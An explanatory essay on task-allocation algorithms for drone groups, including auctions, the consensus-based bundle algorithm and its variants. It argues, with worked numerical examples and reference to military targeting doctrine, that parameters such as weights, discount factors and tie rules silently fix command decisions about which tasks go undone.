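# Task allocation algorithms in drone groups and the command decisions they contain

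## Task allocation and the decisions commanders make

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a group does which job. In groups of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, software increasingly makes these decisions, because one person cannot work out new assignments every time a vehicle drops out or a new job turns up. Economists and operations researchers developed much of the mathematics to match workers to jobs, and roboticists and armed forces later adopted it.

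Suppose one person is supervising six drones, each of which can do one job, and there are nine jobs: four sectors to search, two vehicles to track, two radio relay positions to fill, and a bridge to inspect. The software picks which three jobs go undone in a fraction of a second, by doing arithmetic on numbers that someone entered earlier, perhaps that morning or perhaps two years before at the manufacturer's office. A lieutenant with six scouts and nine jobs would also have to drop three, but both the lieutenant and the captain who asked about it afterwards would know that this was a choice.

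An *agent* is one vehicle or munition that can compute, communicate and take on tasks. A *task* is one thing for an agent to do, such as searching a sector or engaging a target. The *operator* is the person supervising the group through an interface, who may or may not be the commander. The software compares possible assignments using a *score function*, a formula for how much an assignment is worth. Each task has a *weight* in that formula, a number that sets how much the task counts relative to the others. An agent's *bid* is the score it reports it would add by taking a task. An assignment is *conflict-free* if no two agents hold the same task.

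The problem is then to find the conflict-free assignment with the highest total score, without giving any agent more tasks than it can hold:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ uᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task j, Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ L for every agent i, and xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i gets task j, uᵢⱼ measures how well agent i would do task j, wⱼ is the task's weight, and L is the most tasks one agent may hold (1, for the six drones). Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, calculate uᵢⱼ as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost in resources. In their example, they conclude that there should be no preference between a robot that delivers quality 20 at cost 10 and one that delivers quality 15 at cost 5. That may be fine in a warehouse, but a commander might care a good deal which one goes if the cost is the fuel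 for the flight home. The subtraction has already fixed how much fuel a unit of quality is worth.

A smaller case shows what the weights do. Take two agents, three tasks, one task per agent, and these values of uᵢⱼ:

| | Search | Track | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent B | 5 | 2 | 3 |

When every weight is 1, the best total is 10, with A tracking the vehicle, B searching and no drone relaying. If the weight of the relay task rises to 1.5 and nothing on the ground changes, the best total becomes 11, with A relaying, B still searching and no drone tracking the vehicle. The best assignment changes at a relay weight of 1.25.

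The best assignment can be computed quickly as long as each agent takes one task. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds it, and Gerkey and Matarić used the method to solve random problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III. The problem is harder when each agent gets a list of tasks to do in order, because the value of a task then depends on where the agent is coming from and when it will arrive. There are about 726 million ways to divide nine tasks into ordered lists among six agents, and more than 5 × 10²¹ ways to divide nineteen. Scheduling problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large case. *Task Assignment in Variable Capacity Drone Swarms Using Dynamically Stable Matching* (Ventresca, 2025) reaches the usual conclusion that drone swarms should settle for an approximation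 that is close to the best answer and can be found in time. Auctions are a popular way to find one.

An approximation can change which task is abandoned as well as lower the total. The simplest one, the greedy algorithm, assigns the highest-scoring pairing of agent and task, removes both, and repeats. On the table above, with the weights back at 1, it gives the search to A for 6 points and then the relay to B for 3. The total is 9, only a tenth below the best, but the abandoned task is now the tracking. For problems with one task per agent, the greedy total is guaranteed to be at least half the best one, but there is no guarantee about which task is abandoned. Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that the total is usually far better than this minimum.

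### Contracts, auctions and robot markets

The idea of letting machines bargain over tasks goes back to two pieces of work from around 1980. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) described a scheme for networks of computers and tried it in a simulated network of sensors mapping vehicle traffic. A node with a task to give away acts as its manager and broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on one. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner can split the task and become a manager in turn. Bidders and managers can use different criteria for ranking. In the traffic example, a sensor node looked for the nearest manager, while a manager looked for a set of sensors that covered its area with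 a good mix of types.

Smith wrote in a footnote that a single priority number is not generally enough to rank tasks, because it assumes that all nodes agree on what is important and that importance fits on one scale. Twenty-four years later, Gerkey and Matarić required such a number. Their measure of fitness can involve any computation, as long as it produces a single comparable value. It is hard to see how an optimiser could run without one, but Smith's objection still applies.

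Smith also left it to the user to write the ranking procedure for each type of task, and supplied a default that put the newest announcement first if the user didn't. He ranked different types of task the same way, which made engineering sense because another node had probably already won the older ones. In a group of drones, the same default would become the policy on what to attend to whenever nobody had written one. Smith saw a related difficulty in the queue of awarded contracts, where an urgent task could wait behind less important ones. He thought the hard part was finding the criteria for interrupting a task already under way.

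Bertsekas supplied the mathematics of a different auction. The method in Bertsekas (1979), in *A Distributed Algorithm for the Assignment Problem*, works as follows, with agents as the bidders and tasks as the goods:

1. Every task starts at a price of zero, and no agent has a task.
2. An agent without a task computes its profit on each one (value minus current price) and picks the most profitable.
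3. It raises that task's price by at least a fixed minimum increment, ε, and at most by ε plus the gap between its best and second-best profit. It takes the task, and any agent that held the task loses it.
4. Bidding stops when every agent either holds a task or can find none with a positive profit.

Bertsekas proved that the final total falls short of the best possible by at most N × ε, where N is the number of agents or of tasks, whichever is smaller. A small enough ε therefore guarantees the best assignment, though depending on the problem it may take many more rounds to get there. The choice of ε can also change which task goes undone, although most programmers would treat it as a numerical tolerance. In the two-agent table, if A bids first and each bid is as high as the rule allows, the auction with ε at 0.5 finds the best assignment, which leaves the relay undone. With ε at 1.5, A's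 opening bid raises the price of the search task to 2.5, the relay becomes more profitable for B, bidding stops, and nobody tracks the vehicle.

The paper also contains a second version of the auction for cases where every agent must end up with a task. In this version, an agent keeps bidding even if every task would bring it a loss. The engineer's choice of version therefore determines whether an agent may stay idle.

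Around 2000, roboticists began putting such markets on real machines. Bernardine Dias and Anthony Stentz proposed a price-based market in which robots trade tasks as conditions change. Gerkey and Matarić's own system, MURDOCH, was simpler. It gives each new task to the fittest free robot and never reassigns it. This rule always achieves at least a third of the best total possible with hindsight, and no rule can guarantee more if tasks arrive one at a time, can't be predicted and can't be reassigned. But a robot sent on a trivial errand is still unavailable when something serious comes up a minute later.

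Gerkey and Matarić also noticed that the standard robot market assumes sellers place no value on keeping their tasks. This implies that "it is always better to execute a task than not execute it", however badly the robot is likely to do it. They treat this as a technical point about preferences, harmless in the simplest problem but possibly not in more complex markets. A military group that uses such a market will not hold any drone back when a task is available.

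### What kind of problem, and who solves it

The same 2004 paper gave the field its standard way of classifying allocation problems, which uses three distinctions. The first is whether a robot can do several tasks at once. Most mobile robots can't, since they can only be in one place, but a security robot patrolling an office can watch for smoke, open doors and suspicious people at the same time. The second is whether a task needs several robots, as when a package is too heavy for one. The third is whether the team assigns tasks only for the present or plans ahead. A robot soccer team typically reassigns roles about ten times a second without planning ahead, while a delivery team that knows all its packages in advance can build a schedule. The six drones are an easy case in all three respects. If each drone had to be given a list of tasks, or if a target needed two drones, the problem would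 become NP-hard.

The classification assumes that tasks are independent. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias) extended it to tasks whose values and constraints depend on one another, and Sims (2022) describes further work on timing and order. Military tasks frequently depend on one another (someone has to find the target before anyone can engage it), so a function that scores each task separately and adds the results is often a simplification.

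Where the computation happens also matters. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes a hypothetical platoon that clears a building and leaves a few small robots and sensors behind to watch it. One robot, the "chief robot", receives the mission from a soldier, breaks it into tasks such as patrolling the second floor, assigns them, collects reports and revises the plan. This central planner needs everyone's data in one place, and the group is vulnerable if that robot fails. An auctioneer needs less data because agents calculate their own bids and send only those. In a group with no central planner or auctioneer, agents exchange bids with their neighbours until they all hold the same list of winners, as in the consensus-based bundle algorithm of 2009.

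Gerkey and Matarić estimated that a central planner for n robots and n tasks needs about n² messages, while an auction sometimes needs fewer than n. They still recommended central planning by broadcast for groups of fewer than about 200 robots, because it is faster. That advice assumes the robots can communicate by radio, which an enemy with jammers will try to prevent.

For command, the more interesting difference is where the scoring weights are stored. A central planner keeps them in one place, where an operator can in principle read and change them. An auctioneer receives the agents' bids, but not necessarily the calculations behind them. In a group with neither a planner nor an auctioneer, every agent carries a copy of the score function, so an operator who wants to correct a weight during a mission has to reach every agent.

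How much of the allocating the soldier does also depends on the interface. The soldier in Young and Kott's example could assign each robot its task in turn, or pick a ready-made "play" from a menu and adjust a few parameters. If the soldier picks a play, whoever wrote it has done a large part of the allocating. A soldier who is still fighting alongside the platoon will probably pick a play.

### What commanders decide

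The US Army's *FM 3-60 Army Targeting* (2023) states that targets in large-scale combat "far exceed the number of resources available" to find them and act on them. The manual defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them, which is essentially task allocation, and makes it a command responsibility. A student guide to joint targeting from the Joint Chiefs of Staff calls the phase in which forces receive their targets "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment".

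**Ranking targets.** The staff draws up a high-payoff target list, which ranks the targets whose loss would most help the friendly plan, and the commander approves it. An appendix to the manual already includes a matrix, known as CARVER, for scoring targets numerically on criteria such as criticality and vulnerability. An allocation algorithm uses weights in place of the list (in weapon-target assignment, they are the target values). Unlike a ranking, weights also set how much more one target is worth than another. Two targets of the second kind are worth more than one of the first if the weights are 3, 2 and 1, but less if they are 100, 10 and 1. Someone has to decide on these relative values when turning the list into weights, and doctrine doesn't specify who.

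Ranking targets also includes deciding which ones to leave alone. Before a target goes on the list, intelligence staff must assess, among other things, the impact of not acting against it. The formula has no equivalent step and represents an undone task as a column of zeros.

The law of war, other international law or the rules of engagement protect the objects on a no-strike list. Unlike a low weight, the list is naturally written as a constraint that excludes any assignment to strike those objects, however high its score. If an engineer writes it as a large penalty instead, a high enough score can outweigh the penalty, and the algorithm can still assign the strike.

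The main effort is the unit whose task matters most to the mission at a given moment, and other units give up support for it. The commander names the main effort and can shift it. In software, this would be a multiplier on the priority of one sector or group of tasks. The multiplier stays there until somebody changes it, even if the battle moves.

**Accepting risk.** According to the US Army's *FM 3-0* (2022, replaced by a new edition in March 2025), no amount of planning removes uncertainty, so leaders must "make decisions and assume risk". An algorithm can account for risk explicitly, with a limit on how often a plan may do worse than promised. More often, it scores each plan by its average over possible outcomes, so a safe plan and a gamble with the same average count as equal. Scoring by the average therefore also implies an attitude to risk, though perhaps one that nobody chose.

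**Using and withholding assets.** At theatre level, the logistics officer recommends how fast units may use up critical munitions, and the commander approves that rate and how the munitions are distributed. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, quotes the new edition's aim of using all available combat power "to accomplish missions at least cost". What counts as a cost, and how much of it a given result justifies, depends on the mission. A score function represents this judgement with the cost term that Gerkey and Matarić subtract from quality. For an attritable drone (one cheap enough that its owner accepts losing it), an engineer may well have set that term close to zero in advance.

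A reserve is a force that the commander leaves without a task in order to have something to send later. FM 3-60 describes a similar but narrower practice for time-sensitive targets, fleeting targets so important that the joint force commander dedicates sensors and weapons to them in advance. There can be only a few such targets, because assets waiting for them are unavailable for anything else. MURDOCH's rule cannot hold back a reserve, and neither can a market that values completing any task above completing none. For either to keep one, somebody has to put a value on leaving an agent idle or forbid the software to use that agent.

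**Stating intent.** Commander's intent is a short statement of the end state the commander requires and the key tasks for reaching it. It matters most when the plan has broken down or subordinates have lost contact. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a version of it to cope with jamming. In his fictional example, drones carry a list of areas to visit and a high-payoff target list. When they lose their link, they work through the areas in sequence, then fly back towards their operators until they can report what they found. Corbett says key tasks are the part of intent that translates most easily into machine instructions, which seems right. But a sergeant who knows the end state can also see when a key task has become pointless and drop it. Drones out of contact will keep maximising the score function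 they left with, and they can't act on anything the commander meant but didn't include in it.

Armies wrote these rules for human subordinates, and the US Army is still working out what to add for drones. In the US Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*, Richard Creed, who directs its doctrine office, said that most of the past year's effort had gone into fielding the systems and learning to use them, and that the Army would learn what the doctrine should contain as its expertise grew.

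### A test for embedded decisions

Commanders constantly delegate decisions, so building a choice into a score function does not necessarily undermine their authority. Under FM 3-60, which provides for delegation, the commander's targeting guidance should state any delegated responsibility for validating and approving targets. The concern is with choices that have moved into the software without anyone delegating them.

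An *embedded command decision* is a choice of the kind just described that is fixed by a parameter, default or rule in the software. The term applies only if changing that setting would change what the group does and no commander set or saw the setting for this mission. An officer to whom the commander has expressly delegated the choice counts as a commander.

If the relay weight in the two-agent table came from the manufacturer at 1 and nobody looked at it before launch, leaving the relay undone was an embedded decision, because at 1.3 the group would have relayed and stopped tracking. It would have been the commander's own decision if the commander had looked at the weight that morning and kept it at 1. Whether anyone looked at the setting before launch also matters for Smith's newest-first default and Bertsekas's ε, even though neither looks like a statement about priorities. It matters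 for factors missing from the score function too, since they have a weight of zero. Gerkey and Matarić warn that the effects of such omissions can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

The second condition is lenient. A commander who saw a relay weight of 1 on a screen meets it, even if the screen did not show that the group would stop tracking the vehicle once the weight reached 1.25.

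## The consensus-based bundle algorithm, 2009

Researchers usually start from the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) when a group of drones has neither a central planner nor an auctioneer. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). The paper gave one version for agents that take a single task and another for agents that take several, and proved worst-case limits on the speed and solution quality of each. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on drone swarms with poor communications, still treats CBBA as a classical baseline.

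The algorithm came out of work on search-and-track missions. Brunet (2008), in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, tested it in a simulator that the drone maker Aurora Flight Sciences had developed with MIT. It responded faster and tracked better than the algorithm the simulator was then using.

Drones with separate sensors gather different information about the same area. They can reach a common plan by sharing data until they all have the same information, then assigning the tasks. Johnson, Choi and colleagues point out in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* that this can take a long time and a lot of radio traffic. CBBA lets the drones keep their differing information and requires them to agree only on which drone has made the winning bid for each task.

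### One task each

The single-task version, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), is easier to follow. Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for every task. The agents then repeat these steps:

1. An agent without a task works out its score for each one, and ignores any task where that score does not beat the highest bid on its list.
2. It bids its full score on the best of the remaining tasks and enters the bid on its list.
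3. It sends the list to its neighbours, and replaces its own entries with any higher ones it receives.
4. If another agent has made a higher bid on its task, it gives the task up and goes back to step 1.

There are no rising prices here, unlike in Bertsekas's auction, and so there is no ε to choose. An agent bids everything it would add by doing the task, straight away. This keeps the auction short, but the result can be poor. Take two agents and two tasks with these scores:

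| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 9.9 |
| Agent B | 9.9 | 0 |

Suppose agent A can take only one task and values X at 10 and Y at 9.9, while agent B values X at 9.9 and Y at 0. Both bid on X and A wins, which leaves B with nothing useful to do, so the total is 10. If A took Y and B took X, the total would be 19.8. The algorithm misses this assignment because a bid contains only the value the bidder would add, not what the loser could do instead. Bertsekas's auction with a small ε finds it, because the price of X soon rises until Y is more profitable for A.

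Choi and colleagues proved that CBAA has the same guarantee as the greedy algorithm, at least half of the best possible total, so this example is close to the worst case (10 is 50.5% of 19.8). When the highest remaining bid wins, it can rule out at most two assignments in the best plan: the one that gave this task to a different agent, and the one that gave this agent a different task. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or it would have been the highest bid itself. The best plan's total is therefore at most twice the auction's.

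### Building a bundle

In CBBA, each agent can hold several tasks, up to the limit L. It builds its bundle (the list of tasks it has provisionally taken) one task at a time. For each task it doesn't yet hold, the agent tries it at every position in its planned route and calculates how much the route's score would rise. It bids the largest rise, which is its marginal score for the task. It sets aside any task on which another agent has already bid more, adds the remaining task with the highest marginal score, and repeats until the bundle is full or it can't win any more tasks. The bundle lists tasks in the order the agent added them, which may differ from the order in which it will fly to them.

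Neighbouring agents then exchange three lists. The winning-bid list gives the highest current bid for each task, and the winning-agent list gives the agent that made it. The third list contains time stamps recording when an agent last received information about each of the others, directly or through a neighbour, so that agents can tell current information from outdated information. CBAA needs no time stamps because its highest bids only go up. In CBBA, an agent may withdraw a bid because it has lost another task, so the highest bid in circulation may be one that its bidder has since withdrawn.

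For each task, the receiving agent does one of three things. It can *update*, which means copying the sender's entry. It can *reset*, which clears its entry so that the task has no winner. Or it can *leave* its entry alone. The choice depends on which agent each of them has listed as the winner. There are 17 cases in all, and these five give the idea:

| Winner on the sender's list | Winner on the receiver's list | What the receiver does |
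|---|---|---|
| The sender | The receiver | Updates if the sender's bid is higher, otherwise leaves |
| The receiver | The sender | Resets |
| Nobody | The sender | Updates, so the task has no winner |
| A third agent | Nobody | Updates if the sender has newer news of the third agent |
| A third agent | The receiver | Updates if the sender's news is newer and the third agent's bid is higher |

The reset in the second row resolves cases where each of two drones thinks the other has the task and neither does, a mix-up that also happens between human colleagues.

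When an agent learns that it has lost a task, it drops that task and every task it added to its bundle later, because the later bids depended on the earlier task. Suppose a drone takes a sector to search and then adds a relay position beyond it. Its bid for the relay assumes that it will search the sector first. If it loses the sector, it could fly straight to the relay position and arrive sooner, so its old bid is too low, and it might lose the relay to a drone that is worse placed. It therefore releases both tasks and bids again. For a commander, this means that one lost bid on a minor sector can reopen the bidding on several important tasks.

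### What the proofs promise

Choi and colleagues proved that CBBA produces the same assignment as a central greedy procedure that recalculates the scores after each assignment. The agents agree within a number of rounds equal to the number of assignments times the network's diameter, which is the largest number of hops a message needs to get from one agent to another. The half-of-best guarantee for the single-task version also holds for CBBA.

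Six drones making six assignments therefore need at most 6 rounds if they can all hear one another, and at most 30 if they are strung out in a line, where a message takes five hops from end to end. The bound holds because no drone can beat the highest bid in the whole group, so that task is settled once the bid has reached every drone. The highest bid on the remaining tasks then can't be beaten either, and the process repeats until all six assignments are settled.

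This argument requires *diminishing marginal gain*, meaning that adding other tasks to a bundle never raises a task's score. Otherwise an agent could later bid more on a task that seemed settled. The algorithm's performance guarantee depends on the same condition. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) derives the guarantee from a general theorem about submodular functions, for which the value of adding an item never increases as the set grows. If taking on a task also never lowers the total score, and no two agents can hold the same task, greedy choice achieves at least half of the best possible score.

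According to *CC-OPI*, the theory also requires the links that form over a period of time to connect the whole group, though individual links can come and go, and solutions get substantially worse when communication falls below that level. An asynchronous version, one of the methods in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), extends the approach to agents that don't exchange messages in step. The guarantee of half the best score assumes that the agents calculate their bids from accurate information.

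CBBA guarantees only half of the best possible score, but it usually does much better. In 2011, Whitten, Choi and colleagues reported in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* that it scored over 90% of the best possible in simulations.

### What a discount factor decides

Score functions for drones often reduce a task's value for each minute before an agent reaches it. A task with full value R, reached after t minutes, is worth R × λᵗ, where the discount factor λ is a number below one. This formula satisfies the diminishing-gain condition because a detour to another task can only make the agent arrive later. Most people would agree that sooner is better, but the choice of λ also sets how much better, which can determine which task is left undone.

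Suppose drones A and B can take one task each. Two nearby tasks, N and M, are worth 10 each, and a distant task, F, is worth 20.

| | N (worth 10) | M (worth 10) | F (worth 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: minutes to arrive | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| A: score at λ = 0.95 | 9.03 | 8.57 | 11.97 |
| A: score at λ = 0.90 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 6.97 |
| B: minutes to arrive | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| B: score at λ = 0.95 | 8.57 | 9.03 | 12.60 |
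| B: score at λ = 0.90 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 7.75 |

At λ = 0.95, both drones bid on F. B wins because it can get there a minute sooner, A takes N instead, and M goes undone. At λ = 0.90, A bids on N and B bids on M, which leaves F, the most valuable task, undone. Both allocations are the best available for their value of λ, so the algorithm's approximation didn't cause either task to be left undone.

F is worth twice as much as M and takes B seven minutes longer to reach, so B goes to F only if tasks take more than seven minutes to lose half their value, which means a λ above about 0.906. They take about 13.5 minutes at a λ of 0.95 and about 6.6 at 0.90. A commander could probably give a sensible estimate of how long a task takes to lose half its value, but I doubt that many could say whether λ should be 0.95 or 0.90.

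The discount factor can also differ from task to task, since a bridge will still be there in ten minutes and a vehicle may not. Suppose F is the bridge and keeps its full value, while N and M are still discounted by a factor of 0.90 a minute. Both drones now bid 20 for F, so the outcome depends on the rule for ties. Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, give ties to the robot with the lowest ID, which they describe as standard. If A has the lower ID, it flies to the bridge, B takes M, and N goes undone. If B has the lower ID, it flies to the bridge, A takes N, and M goes undone. The total is 28.1 either way, but the tie rule decides which task is abandoned, and the programmer who writes it is unlikely to think of it as making that decision.

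The limit on tasks per agent also affects whether every task is assigned. If each drone could hold two tasks, the drones would take all three tasks at either discount factor, because a discounted value never quite reaches zero. One of the tasks might be done late, however. Aznar and colleagues note that engineers typically keep the limit small so that robots stay focused on high-priority objectives and the bidding stays manageable. A low limit also leaves more tasks unassigned when there are more tasks than places.

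So urgency, ties and the length of the list can each settle what goes undone, alongside the weights themselves. Each is an embedded command decision unless a commander set it or saw it before the mission. (An MIT experiment in 2012 let operators reset the weights while a mission was running.)

### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on the facts

CBBA agents calculate bids from their own information and don't have to reconcile it with each other's. Suppose A's map is wrong, and A expects to reach F in 5 minutes when the flight really takes 10. With λ at 0.95 for every task, A bids 15.48 and beats B's accurate bid of 12.60. B takes M instead, and N goes undone. Every agent now holds the same list of winners, and no two have the same task, but the plan is based on A's mistaken flight time. The score drops only slightly in this case, from about 21.6 to 21.0, but the wrong drone is on its way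 to the most valuable task and a different task has no drone.

In any auction, an agent that overestimates what it can do bids too high and is therefore more likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. The algorithm compares bids but has no step for checking them.

A conflict-free assignment guarantees only that no two agents hold the same entry on the task list. If two drones spot the same vehicle and log it at slightly different locations, the list has two entries for it, and the group can send two drones to that vehicle without the algorithm detecting a conflict.

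The design still makes sense for drones with weak radio links, which might otherwise spend much of the mission comparing maps. But an operator shouldn't take the group's agreement on a plan as evidence that the drones have the facts right. Soldiers who agree on a plan have usually talked about what they can see, while these drones can agree without comparing maps.

### Tasks that are worth more together

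Commanders often want the opposite of diminishing gains. The point of massing force is that enough of it in one place achieves something that the same force spread out would not. Half the force may achieve nothing. Plain CBBA cannot represent this, because it lets only one agent hold each task and forbids a task's score to rise when the agent takes on another. (Putting several weapons on one target is the business of weapon-target assignment, an older family of methods.)

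The ban on rising scores has a practical reason, which Johnson and colleagues show with two agents and two tasks. Put numbers on their example. Task 1 is worth 10 to agent 1, and task 2 is worth 12 to it if it already has task 1, but nothing otherwise. For agent 2, the two tasks are the other way round:

1. Agent 1 bids 10 on task 1 and then 12 on task 2. Agent 2 bids 10 on task 2 and then 12 on task 1.
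2. They exchange bids. Each has lost its first task by 12 to 10, so it drops that task and the one it added afterwards. Neither agent now has anything, and neither can bid on its second task, which is worth nothing to it alone.
3. Both agents start again with the same bids as before, and the cycle never ends.

This can happen whenever two tasks are close together and far from the drones, and the score function subtracts fuel. The first task's score is reduced by the fuel for the whole flight out, while the second task needs almost no extra fuel and so gets a higher score. Johnson and colleagues found that such functions very often lead to cycling, and they say there is no simple way to detect it, because a cycle can involve any number of agents and tasks.

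Engineers have usually dealt with this by changing the score function. They might measure the fuel for every task from the drone's starting point, as if each task needed a separate flight. The bidding then ends, but the score function no longer reflects that a drone already going to one task could easily do a neighbouring one. The engineers have changed the mission's priorities to satisfy a proof. Johnson and colleagues say that these workarounds typically perform poorly and are hard to design.

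Under their own fix, *bid warping*, an agent ranks tasks by their true scores but never sends a bid higher than the lowest one already in its bundle. In the example, agent 1 would still add task 2 for its value of 12, but would bid only 10. Agent 2 would do the same with the tasks reversed, and a tie rule that favours agent 1 would give it both tasks, which is sensible for two tasks side by side. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the method to divide observations among satellites, where scores don't reliably diminish either.

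Bid warping can make it harder to work out afterwards why a group acted as it did. Bids are the easiest part of the decision to record, because agents send them over the network. With warping, a log would list agent 1's bid for the second task as 10, although the agent had valued the task at 12 when choosing it.

Bid warping only helps when one agent does both tasks. For tasks that depend on what other agents do, Whitten and colleagues developed coupled-constraint CBBA. They say that such dependence comes mainly from the rules of engagement, which can often be written as logical conditions and timing rules. One task may depend on another (as damage assessment depends on a strike), two tasks may depend on each other, or two may exclude each other. Before the mission, an engineer enters these relationships in one table and the timing rules in another.

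Agents bid separately, so one has to bid before the others. For one-way dependence, the extension uses *pessimistic* bidding, in which an agent may bid on a task only if the tasks it depends on already have winners. If two tasks depend on each other, this would leave both agents waiting forever, so the extension uses *optimistic* bidding. An agent may take one of the tasks before another agent has taken the other, and hold it for a set number of rounds. If the other task still has no winner by then, the agent gives up its task and loses one of a limited number of attempts. After using them all, it may bid on that task only pessimistically.

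Whitten and colleagues warn that these settings need care, because a short time-out discourages agents from taking joint tasks and a long one slows agreement. The time-out is measured in rounds of bidding, which may be too short for a commander to notice. But it can determine whether the group ever attempts a job that needs two drones, or splits up to do smaller jobs alone. A commander makes a similar judgement about how long to wait for support before giving up on a joint operation.

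They tested the extension in a simulation with 16 drones of three types: three that could strike, five that could guide a strike or observe, and eight that could only take pictures. A strike was worth up to 100 points, a damage assessment 50 and a look at an object 10. Plain CBBA's score levelled off above about ten activities (groups of related tasks), while the extended version's score kept rising up to the maximum of 30 activities. Both assigned roughly the same number of tasks, but in plain CBBA a growing number of them could not be carried out because a partner was missing. The comparison is a little unfair to plain CBBA, which could not represent most of the constraints, but it shows that a plan can assign many tasks and still be partly useless. The extension needed more calculation, and its message traffic grew roughly in line with the number of tasks, while plain CBBA's hardly changed.

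In setting the simulation's point values, the researchers also decided in advance that every confirmed hostile object should be struck, and only observed if no strike team was available. A strike was worth 100 points and observation 10, and the two tasks excluded each other. Commanders and intelligence officers argue about whether to strike a target or keep watching it, because a destroyed target yields no more information.

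Some rules of engagement fit into such a table better than others. A rule that no drone may strike unless another is measuring the target's position fits well, because it is a dependence between two tasks. When a rule depends on whether somebody is showing hostile intent, that judgement must be made first, and the table can record only its result.

The extension can also be used to send more than one drone to a target. Whitten and colleagues give the example of a target that is much less likely to escape if two drones track it. Suppose one tracker is worth 6 points and two are worth 20. The engineer enters two tasks worth 10 points each that must be assigned together, and a third task worth 6 that excludes both. The group can then choose between sending a pair and sending one drone. Bidding can assign a second drone only to targets where somebody foresaw the need and entered a value for the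 pair.

### Bidding on groups and sending fewer messages

Recent work on CBBA aims to improve its routes and reduce its radio traffic. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which robots bid on groups of nearby tasks instead of single ones. Before bidding, each robot links every task to its nearest neighbour and splits the result into chains. All the robots have the same task list, so they get the same chains without sending any messages. A robot can then claim a whole chain or part of one, or take either from another robot. The bid is mainly the distance from the end of the robot's current route to the chain. When claims clash, the robots compare the total travel distance of the competing plans.

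Rodriguez and colleagues ran 1,000 random test worlds for each of four team sizes, from 5 to 20 robots, and compared the results with the shortest possible total distance. The grouping method had a median of about 97% of optimal, against 81–84% for CBBA, and typically needed about one fewer round. CBBA's results also varied more, falling below 65% in some worlds. These figures measure something different from the earlier one of over 90%, so they don't contradict it. CBBA's guarantee applies to the total score, and the researchers note that it is much weaker for travel distance. Their tests also assumed identical robots that could all communicate directly with one another, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with mixed drones and patchy radio.

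Minimizing total distance also sets a policy on priorities. Every robot has to treat all tasks as equally important, every task must be done, and the total is the same even if one task waits until the end of a long route. In the best solutions some robots stay idle because using them would add distance. A commander might be glad to have them in reserve, but they are idle only because of where they started.

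*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) keeps CBBA's bidding but has agents communicate in response to events rather than continuously. This reduced the number of messages by up to 52%, and the paper proves that the solutions are as good as CBBA's.

The variant by Aznar and colleagues goes further and does not preserve that equivalence. A robot starts a round of consensus if it has a new bundle, if its bid on its main task has changed by more than a threshold, or if it could outbid a known winner by a set margin. If none of these happens for long enough, a timer starts a round anyway, at an interval that depends on how many tasks the robot has been losing. Aznar and colleagues combined this with a behaviour tree, a ranked set of rules that tells each robot what to do next and how to recover when an action fails.

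They tested it in a simulated rescue with 20 robots and 100 victims at a time. Each robot had one of three colours and could rescue only victims with the same colour. The totals over 50 runs were:

| Method | Victims rescued | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree, no communication | 21,725 | 0 |
| Plain CBBA | 21,756 | 271,415 |
| Behaviour tree and CBBA at fixed intervals | 32,807 | 81,153 |
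| Behaviour tree and CBBA triggered by events | 31,800 | 27,853 |

The event-triggered version rescued 46% more victims than plain CBBA with a tenth of the messages. The version with fixed intervals rescued about as many victims (the difference is not statistically significant), so the extra rescues came from combining CBBA with a behaviour tree. The event triggers cut the messages by another two thirds. Plain CBBA rescued hardly any more victims than robots that never communicated, although its robots made far fewer wasted trips to victims of the wrong colour.

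The event-triggered version lost its advantage in rescues when there were many more victims. With 500 at a time, plain CBBA rescued 23% more but sent about 34 times as many messages. Whether the extra rescues justify the extra messages depends on how scarce radio capacity is and how much a rescue matters. Engineers make that decision when they choose the thresholds, which Aznar and colleagues tuned by hand. They did not study how sensitive the results are to those values, and they have not yet tried the system on real robots.

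The score function in these tests was even simpler than the one with the discount factor. A victim's value was one divided by the distance to the robot, or a tenth of that if their colours didn't match. The formula had no term for how badly victims were hurt or how long they had waited, so a robot choosing between two victims of its own colour went to the nearer one. In the 100-victim runs, even the better methods rescued only about a fifth of the victims.

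## Target values and munition costs in weapon-target assignment, 1958 to 2026

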